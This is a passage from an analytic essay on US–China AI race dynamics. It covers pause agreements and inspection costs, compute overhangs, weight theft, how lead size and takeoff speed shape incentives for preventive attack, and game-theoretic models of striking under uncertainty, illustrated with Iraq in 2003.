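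Computing power grows 16-fold in those two years, but catch-up time falls by only about half, because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and extra chips don't speed up copying in the model. For a follower that copied nothing, catch-up time would fall by almost three-quarters.

Gan gives each outcome a value to work out how much inspection the leader needs to respond before the follower catches up. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore no longer better than keeping the agreement once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

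As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the same 32 percent chance, and the price of inspection rises:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Price of enough inspection, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Neither country will accept an inspection burden above 1.5, the difference in value between cooperating and racing. The burden of enough inspection to deter cheating reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, each country would rather race than accept that much inspection.

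Even before that date, the agreement offers limited protection, because a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average but still lets about two-thirds of attempts succeed. A government that wanted more safety would have to pay for more inspection and would reach its limit sooner.

The date is sensitive to the details of the example:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
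|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never |

With cheaper inspection, the agreement lasts almost to the scheduled end of the pause. After month 31.8, a party that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted anyway.

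The lag, the initial catch-up time, the values of the outcomes, the price of inspection and the growth of computing power are all assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as AI projects take longer to complete, which would make the dates later. The fall in catch-up time depends less on these assumptions, because it happens whenever the follower keeps adding chips that it could use for research.

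Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader stays paused for all 36 months, the leader still finishes the takeoff first, less than four months after it restarts. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive in this example.

Fear of the race can also weaken the agreement. In a version where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes racing less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

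As a pause goes on, the follower gains a window of opportunity and the leader's response window closes. The leader's stock of chips is growing too, so the follower has a similar reason to worry. If the leader could gain a decisive advantage by secretly making as much progress as the first 12 months of the takeoff would have brought, the agreement would fail at month 12.4. Inspectors who counted chips could see the problem coming from the beginning, but a government that watched only test scores would see no change, because neither country's AI is improving.

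### A published breakthrough

Chips can suddenly become an overhang if someone publishes a much better method. In Gan's model, a method that made each chip four times as productive in research would help the follower as much as a year's growth in computing power. If it appeared a year into the pause, the follower's catch-up time would immediately fall from 8.6 to 5.7 months. An agreement that should have held for almost seven more months would already be past its limit.

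When there is no pause, the effect of a newly published method depends on what the lead consists of. If the leader was ahead because of private methods and the published one is just as good, the leader's window of opportunity closes and the follower becomes less vulnerable. But if the leader has many more chips, as the United States did in 2024 with five times as many as China, it can use the new method on a much larger scale, and the follower may become more vulnerable. A country with many chips and few leading researchers could suddenly become a serious rival.

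Online commenters discussed how likely this is in response to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another doubts that a small laboratory could do this, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading models use seem rare.

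The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a partial precedent. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success on it. But OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 2022, because developers needed years to scale the design up. If a comparable discovery came now, developers would already have far more chips to scale it up with.

Everyone would know about the new method once it was published, but they couldn't be sure who had started training a model with it. Secrecy would remove even that warning. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from the public, each could run it without the other knowing.

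### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. A spy who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the same model. Theft could therefore erase in a day a lead that took months to build. Publication and distillation usually erase less of a lead.

A follower that steals the leader's best model might not stay level for long. Suppose the follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power, steals the model 12 months into Gan's 18-month takeoff, and copies nothing afterward. When the leader finishes six months later, the follower is, by Gan's equations, only 49 percent of the way through and about three months behind. A later theft would matter more, because the leader would have less time to pull ahead again.

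During a pause, the leader would not regain a lead lost to theft, so the theft would remove the time that protects the agreement. Gan finds that when two countries have equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If being ahead is enough to win, no amount of inspection deters cheating. If the cheating country needs a larger lead to gain anything, the other country still has some time to respond, and an agreement may be possible.

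Theft closes the leader's window of opportunity and makes the follower less vulnerable, so it may also weaken the follower's motive for preventive action. The leader might not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the thief has reason to keep quiet. The leader could then go on making threats based on an advantage it no longer had. If it did discover the theft, it might see a short window in which to act before the follower put the model to use.

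Slowing a country's AI development can reduce what a thief would gain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that if American progress were slower, the models Chinese companies could steal would be less capable and the algorithms worse.

### Whether pauses create dangerous overhangs

Critics of a pause in AI development often argue that chips would pile up in the meantime and that the burst of progress afterward would be more dangerous than steady progress. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new model, and rival governments would have less time to respond. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

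The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful. Gan's model supports the weaker claim. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, because the laboratory makes up the rest of the lost time after it resumes.

Whether a pause does harm depends partly on what makes AI development dangerous. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a 12-month pause that produces no safety knowledge. A pause that begins at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later spends less time with very capable but unsafe AI. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the laboratory spends those 12 months with a model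 that is already dangerous.

These results assume that if AI improves twice as fast, the monthly danger from training new models also doubles. If the danger rose faster than that, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. The calculation covers accidents and loss of control, but not the risk that a rival would attack because it had only weeks to respond.

Plan A would create an especially large overhang. From about 2030, the United States and China would hold back AI software while building far more chips, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If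 the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would be 25 times as fast and last about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and last less than a day.

Plan A would create an algorithmic overhang too. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods.

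The fastest of these figures is hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time, so if an experiment needs a week, more chips won't finish it in a day. Gan also gets smaller speedups, of 10 times in 2033 and 100 times in 2040, by assuming that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. But even a tenfold speedup would shorten a one-year takeoff to about five weeks, too short for a government that needs five months to respond.

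Plan A relies on a threat to keep the deal from collapsing. Each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. In effect, the two countries would agree to preventive action in advance. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the cheating country would probably destroy the other side's data centers in return. A few days' hesitation could also be too long.

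History offers little evidence of sudden catch-up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, where the Second World War stopped progress in 1939 while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also slowed and then surged, but technical difficulties caused those delays.

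AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers may leave the field while it lasts. A ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chips might improve more slowly.

In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The treaty restricted battleships until 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in those years, and the American navy's tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The author replied that the tonnage figures were unreliable, that navies grow mainly in response to the international situation, and that the United States would have built a huge wartime fleet with or without the treaty.

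The historical evidence applies best to a ban that discourages investment in chips, and has little relevance to Plan A, under which governments would keep building them. A reader of AI Impacts also observed that many technologies advance through research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Better AI can also speed up AI research, unlike a faster car, which doesn't help engineers design the next one.

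Supporters of a pause reply that it could limit chips as well. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that an overhang doesn't matter if a limit on computing power for training is stable and nobody can evade it. Slower growth in chips would also delay AI directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if OpenAI's computing power grows more slowly, as the company has forecast, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The estimate assumes that software improvements alone don't set off a runaway acceleration.

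Davidson leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a similar tradeoff, in which reducing one kind of overhang increases the others.

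Racing ahead to use up the chips would not necessarily avoid an overhang either. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (If Anyone Builds It) notes that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be smart enough to discover new algorithms. If they were more efficient, the same chips could suddenly do much more.

A limit on chips would also remove the time limit Gan describes. If neither country could add computing power during a pause, the follower's catch-up time and the cost of adequate inspection would stay the same. The agreement could last as long as both countries valued it, but inspectors would have to look for hidden chips and chip factories as well as secret training runs.

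## Which side feels the pressure: narrow and wide leads at different speeds

The phrase "use it or lose it" comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes weapons that a state might have to fire before an enemy destroyed them. In a race for advanced AI, it can describe pressure on either side. A leader that expects its rival to catch up may want to exploit its advantage before losing it. A follower that expects the leader to pull away may want to use force while that can still change the outcome.

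The leader has reason to hurry if the gap is going to close, and the follower if it is going to widen. Either can happen in Sytsma's model of economic competition, where some early advantages fade and others reinforce themselves. Both governments could be under pressure if they disagreed about whether the gap would close or widen, or if they both expected it to widen first and close later.

A narrow lead makes the leader more tempted to take preventive action, because it could lose first place after a small setback. The follower may be less tempted, because it can hope to win by racing. A wide lead makes the leader less tempted and may make the follower more so, because the follower has less hope of catching up.

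### Four combinations of speed and lead

Suppose that a narrow lead is two months and a wide one is 12 months, and that a fast takeoff lasts 18 months and a slow one ten years. The follower stays the same number of months behind throughout. The fast takeoff follows Gan's 18-month path, and the slow one follows the same curve stretched evenly over ten years. This gives:

| Takeoff and lead | Capability gap when the leader finishes | Time until the follower finishes too | Time from the leader's halfway mark to its finish |
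|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, narrow | 40% | 2 months | 2.9 months |
| Fast, wide | 90% | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| Slow, narrow | 9% | 2 months | 19.5 months |
| Slow, wide | 38% | 12 months | 19.5 months |

A two-month lead in the fast takeoff produces about the same capability gap as a 12-month lead in the slow one. But in the slow takeoff the leader keeps its advantage six times as long, and a follower that waits until the halfway mark still has a year and a half to respond. These figures assume that capability stops rising at the end of the takeoff. The leader's advantage would last longer if its AI kept improving.

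When the takeoff is fast and the lead is narrow, the leader has a large advantage for only two months. It is most tempted to use force as soon as it finishes, although two months may be too short to turn the advantage into military power. The follower will probably prefer racing to fighting until it realizes it will lose, which may happen only in the last weeks before the leader finishes. The two sides' temptations therefore peak close together, and both governments could be considering force at the same time.

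In a fast takeoff with a wide lead, the follower is only 10 percent of the way through when the leader finishes, so racing is hopeless. A follower that needs five months to respond can't wait for the leader's halfway mark. It is most tempted to act early, before the takeoff or in its first months, when it has little more than forecasts to go on. The leader is in no hurry at first, but it becomes more tempted to act over the following year as the follower approaches the same capability. The follower passes its own halfway mark nine months after the leader finishes, and the leader then has less than three months to stop it.

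Both temptations are weakest in a slow takeoff with a narrow lead. The leader's advantage is small, the follower may overtake it, and neither can expect to gain much from a war. A crisis over something else is more likely to create pressure than any stage of the takeoff.

In a slow takeoff with a wide lead, the follower can see defeat coming long before it happens. It is most tempted to act preventively midway, once the trend is convincing but before the leader is out of reach. The leader is most tempted late, if the follower starts to close the gap. The American atomic monopoly was a wide lead of this kind. The forum essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

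### Sabotage and large attacks

A narrow lead reduces the follower's need for force, though sabotage that delayed the leader even briefly could put the follower ahead. Overcoming a wide lead might require the follower to destroy much of the leader's AI industry.

These invented numbers show how this could affect the choice. The follower would lose 100 if it were dominated, 15 if it carried out sabotage and 60 if it launched a large attack, including losses from the retaliation it expects.

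| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being dominated if the follower only races | 55% | 95% |
| Chance after sabotage | 20% | 85% |
| Chance after a large attack | 10% | 20% |
| Net gain from sabotage | 20 | −5 |
| Net gain from a large attack | −15 | 15 |

With the narrow lead, the follower does best to race and sabotage the leader. With the wide lead, sabotage isn't worthwhile, and only a large attack improves the follower's position. If a large attack cost more than 75, as a war between nuclear powers almost certainly would, the follower would not attack in either case, and with the wide lead it would have no useful form of force.

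### The RAND framework

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), provide the most systematic treatment of these incentives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. They consider what would follow politically if rapid progress toward AGI continued, without taking a position on whether it is technically close.

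Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes them in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

The expected shift depends on both speed and lead. Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages". Clark infers that AI would cause less pressure if it spread slowly through the economy and the military, because lagging countries would think they had time to catch up.

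Some support for this comes from RAND's exercises, in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to a hypothetical AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. They don't have to live with the results, so their advice may be bolder than a real government's decisions.

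A state has no reason to attack unless it thinks force will prevent its decline. A faster takeoff leaves less time for an attack to work, and a wider lead means the attack must cause a longer delay.

The harm an attacker would suffer depends more on nuclear weapons and the risk of escalation than on the pace of AI. A leader with much better AI might still expect to suffer less from attacking than a follower would. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

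The inevitability of conflict is the variable that depends least on speed or lead. Conflict here includes armed conflict and the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger. A government that trusts a rival may tolerate a wide lead, while one that expects the rival to destroy it may find even a small lead alarming. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violence between two states makes attacks on nuclear facilities more likely, which suggests that this variable matters in practice.

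After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They consider preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, contains the same two conclusions.

Their variables suggest why the leader might be the more likely attacker. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so the danger of a rival getting it is less speculative. The leader may also be strong enough to attack without intolerable losses. A follower would have to attack a stronger state on the basis of a forecast. Schub also found that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state is still much weaker than its rival, which fits this argument. But while the United States had an atomic monopoly, it did not attack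 the Soviet Union, and Japan attacked the stronger United States in 1941.

American analysts have begun to consider intervention by the leading side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) covered the report for the news site Futurism in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

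Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The follower's temptation should peak during the second phase and the leader's during the third. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. He also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. A follower that expected theft to succeed would have an alternative to attacking.

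### The Manhattan trap

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate leaves open how dangerous a race would be if governments fully believed the arguments for racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider that case in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Without defending these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

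If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. Once the project had succeeded, it would be too late to act. An all-out war would be as bad as defeat, but the rival might hope to keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

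They concede that a state could race without a significant risk of war in three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to beat them. It might keep its project secret, which they think unlikely because outsiders can monitor energy use, construction and supply chains. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a close race.

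The exception for a close race is the clearest argument that a narrow lead can calm a follower. But both states in such a race would have to put nearly everything into going faster, leaving no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a follower that can't steal the leader's work has more reason to attack. If security is weak, the follower can keep up by spying, and the leader loses its margin.

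Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage is more likely to come from a very fast takeoff than a gradual one. If progress were gradual, the losing side would see the outcome coming and could intervene early, and its own AI would probably improve as the new methods spread. But a very fast takeoff would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy democracy at home by giving a few people overwhelming power.

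They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is more than one-ninth, so a state needs only a little trust in the other to hold back.

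That result depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the state would hold back only if it were at least 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If the payoff were more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did. The problem would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which is how RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models it. A wide lead could push the leader in this direction, because it has more to gain by continuing if it is sure of winning and confident in its safety methods.

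*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from a model in which an uncontrolled AI harms everyone equally. If whoever finishes first has a 10 percent chance of losing control, a state faces the same expected harm from a catastrophe whether it wins or loses the race. It therefore still prefers to win, however terrible the catastrophe would be. This reasoning assumes that someone will finish the race. Katzke and Futerman instead compare racing with an agreement under which nobody finishes. Because the agreement would prevent the catastrophe, all of the expected harm counts against racing.

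An agreement would still need a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, with an equally bad result. The United States will then build superintelligence unless it has a reliable way to reduce the 20 percent chance.

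### The triple risk and the disputed premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take a position between the two in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They argue that a country racing to AGI risks triggering a war, losing control of the AI, and being overtaken. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that racing is dangerous, but are less sure that it would lead to preventive war.

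They doubt that governments would attack, partly because superintelligence is still theoretical and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. That would make policymakers careless about safety but also less likely to attack. An attack might not work, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

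Rendall and colleagues think this restraint could disappear. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. They also expect a race to increase the risk that a crisis ends in war over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

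Much of the disagreement about the likelihood of war is about whether leaders will believe in superintelligence in time. Katzke and Futerman assume that they will, while Burdette and Demelash treat this as something that can vary. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a follower's leaders come to believe in superintelligence while they can still act, and a one-in-three chance that they then attack. The overall risk of attack is about 3 percent, which is low in absolute terms, even though the race would be very dangerous if leaders held the beliefs that justify racing.

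Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not yet hold these beliefs. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. This reduces the immediate danger of a Chinese attack. If Katzke and Futerman are right, it also removes much of the United States' reason to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

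Researchers also disagree about whether an attack could work and stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble that it could. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose deterrence proposal relies on sabotage, consider sabotage relatively easy. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might attack if they believed that they could avoid a general war and that they otherwise faced enemies bent on destroying them. Few governments are likely to be confident that both are true.

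Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned with an attack by the follower before superintelligence exists, while Burdette and Demelash think it relatively more likely that the leader would attack to keep its monopoly. The difference stems partly from how long they expect an advantage to last. A leader with a complete and permanent advantage could simply give orders, so it would need a preventive war only if its advantage were large but temporary. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both situations and describes both the period before AGI emerges and the period afterward as potentially dangerous.

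### Narrow leads against wide ones

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that only a "healthy lead" would give the United States and its allies a margin for error during the most dangerous period. With a large enough lead, the United States could use some of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

This is a good argument about accidents. A leader two months ahead that delays its work by three months for safety tests may lose the race, while a leader 12 months ahead would probably still win. But the longer lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe.

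The argument is weaker when applied to preventing war. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. A wide lead makes the first assumption less safe because it takes away China's hope of winning by other means. Using the lead to work on safety would narrow it, which could reassure China but would also give the United States more reason to worry about being overtaken.

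Narrow leads therefore seem to raise the risk of accidents and low-level sabotage, while wide leads seem to raise the risk of major preventive attacks, particularly in a fast takeoff, where the follower has the most to lose and the least time to negotiate. The historical evidence supports fear of an attack by a strong leader more than fear of one by a desperate follower, but it comes mostly from nuclear programs and conventional arms. Between nuclear powers, the expected damage from war may keep the risk of a major attack low, however wide the lead.

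A lead may be most dangerous when one side learns that it is larger or smaller than they believed. A follower that believes it is two months behind has reason to keep racing. If it then learns that the leader has an unreleased model a year ahead of its own, it loses hope of catching up and may have only weeks in which force could still matter. A leader counting on a year's margin would face a similar shock if it discovered that its rival had stolen its best model.

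## Uncertainty about how close a rival is to a threshold

A government can only estimate when a rival will reach a dangerous threshold, and it may have to decide whether to act before anyone can show that the estimate is right. Most of what scholars know about such decisions comes from nuclear weapons programs, which states often hide and outsiders often misjudge.

### When a buildup can be hidden

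Fearon's model treats a shift in power as something that happens to both states, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, which a threat can change. If the rival is sure to see the buildup, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival might miss it, the state may try to present its new power as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

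In this model, a target secretly decides whether to build up its forces. If it does, an observer finds proof with probability *s*; if it doesn't, the observer finds nothing. An observer that finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the target is innocent or has hidden its buildup, and must choose between striking and leaving the target alone.

Let *E* be the power the target would gain at the observer's expense, *C* the observer's loss from striking, and *k* the price of the buildup. If *E* is greater than *C*, the observer strikes whenever it finds proof, and the target has wasted *k*. The target is better off not building if

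(1 − *s*)*E* ≤ *k*

The left side is the expected gain from a buildup that might escape notice. Suppose the total stake is 100, *E* is 40, *C* is 20 and *k* is 10. The target then stays peaceful if the chance of detection is at least 75 percent.

Below 75 percent, neither side can follow a predictable policy. If the target never built, the observer would never strike without proof, and building would pay. If the target always built, the observer would always strike, and building would be pointless. In equilibrium, the target builds with probability *C*/(*sC* + (1 − *s*)*E*), which leaves an observer without proof indifferent between striking and waiting. The observer holds back with probability *k*/((1 − *s*)*E*), which leaves the target indifferent about building. With the numbers above, this gives:

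| Chance of detecting a buildup | Chance the target builds | Chance of a strike | Share of strikes that hit a state that was not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

Better detection steadily reduces the share of mistaken strikes, but the overall risk of a strike falls only slightly until detection reaches 75 percent, when it drops to zero. A moderate improvement in transparency might therefore make strikes less likely to be mistaken without making them much rarer. Real governments don't choose war by chance, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

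The model also implies that more effective strikes are more likely to hit a target that isn't building. A strike that sets the target back for longer gives the attacker more years of safety for the same losses, which has roughly the same effect as lowering *C*. If *C* falls from 20 to 10 and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the target builds only 40 percent of the time, because its rival now strikes on less suspicion. But a rival without proof still strikes half the time, since that frequency depends on what the target stands to gain. The total chance of a strike falls slightly, from 67 to 60 percent, while the share of strikes that are mistaken rises from 25 to 50 percent.

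In a version of Debs and Monteiro's model where the two states interact repeatedly, the observer can offer the target concessions not to build, for as long as no proof of a buildup appears. A target that could probably cheat unnoticed will want large concessions, and the larger they are, the more the observer can gain by striking to avoid making them. Debs and Monteiro find that such a deal can fail even if both states are very patient.

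### How an estimate sets the date of a crisis

An observer may know that a program exists without knowing how advanced it is. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a program with two stages. The observer would tolerate a program in the first stage and attack one in the second, but reliable reports on its progress arrive only by chance. If too much time passes without a report, the observer attacks on suspicion.

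Suppose that the program has a 20 percent chance each year of completing whichever stage it is in, and that everyone would notice a finished weapon. Bas and Coe's formula then gives the chance that the program has reached the second stage after *n* years without a report as *n*/(*n* + 5), which is 17 percent after one year, 38 percent after three and 50 percent after five. An observer that attacks once this chance reaches 50 percent will attack in year five, and is as likely to be wrong as right about the stage. But if a report in year four shows that the program is still in its first stage, the chance falls to zero and the date of the attack moves to year nine.

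The crisis date thus depends on both the program and when the observer last had reassuring news. Two states could run identical programs, yet luck in their research or in their rivals' spying could leave one with a weapon and the other at war.

To test the theory, Bas and Coe examined when potential attackers thought a program was close to success, defined as a likely completion date within four years. They conclude that programs' progress and intelligence estimates explain most outcomes. The test covered only 22 episodes and relied mainly on American estimates, because other potential attackers' intelligence records were not available.

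### Two observers with the same best guess

Two governments can expect a rival to reach a threshold on the same date and still disagree about when to act. Suppose both expect month 24, but one gives equal odds to every month from 18 to 30 and the other to every month from 0 to 48. Each acts when the chance that the rival will cross the threshold in the coming month exceeds a limit.

| Highest monthly risk the government accepts | More certain observer acts | Less certain observer acts |
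|---|---|---|
| 2% | Month 18 | At once |
| 5% | Month 18 | About month 28 |

For the more certain observer, the risk is zero until month 18 and then jumps to one in 12, or 8.3 percent. The less certain observer faces a risk of one in 48, or 2.1 percent, from the beginning. That risk rises slowly, because each month without the event leaves fewer months in which it could happen, and reaches one in 20 at month 28. Uncertainty therefore makes a cautious government act sooner and one that tolerates more risk act later.

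This calculation assumes that everyone would notice the rival crossing the threshold, as they would notice a nuclear test. If nobody would, a month without news is no evidence that the rival is still below the threshold, and observers must consider the chance that it has already crossed. A government that won't let this chance exceed 10 percent must act in month 19 if it is the more certain observer and by month 5 if it is the less certain one. If the limit is 60 percent, the more certain observer acts in month 25 and the less certain one in month 29. The less certain observer acts first whenever the limit is below 50 percent. Whether or not the crossing would be noticed, a government whose response takes five months would have to start five months earlier.

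### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. That month, President George W. Bush said "we cannot wait for the final proof". The United States invaded in March 2003, and its investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

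Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. The United States couldn't rule out a hidden weapons program, and it expected a quick victory that would remove the danger permanently. In their model, these conditions make a strike on a state that isn't building weapons most likely.

American forces had been gathering in the region for months before the invasion of Iraq, and their commanders preferred to fight before the summer heat. The date did not depend on Iraq reaching any milestone. UN inspectors had returned to the country in November, and on March 7 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program.

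In Bas and Coe's model, such a report would have returned American suspicion to zero. The report had little effect, partly because Iraq had hidden a large program from the same agency before 1991, and inspections can reassure a government only if it trusts them. Another explanation is that the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein in any case and used uncertainty about his weapons as a justification.

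It is also puzzling that Iraq obstructed inspectors for years when it had so little to hide. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) accepts that Saddam feared inspectors would record where Iraq kept its arms and that enemies would use the information, but this fear doesn't explain why he risked an invasion. Schram suggests Saddam was thinking of December 1998, when the United States responded to Iraq's obstruction with four days of bombing. If he expected another limited bombing campaign, defiance would have seemed less dangerous.

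Schram concludes that a state's skill at limited attacks can embolden a rival and lead to more war. The rival builds more because it expects only limited force, and may then provoke a full-scale war by misjudging what the state will accept. Schram's examples of limited attacks include cyberattacks, so the argument could apply to sabotaging AI projects. Rivals might be less afraid of provoking a state known for effective sabotage.

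### Iran from 2012 to 2026

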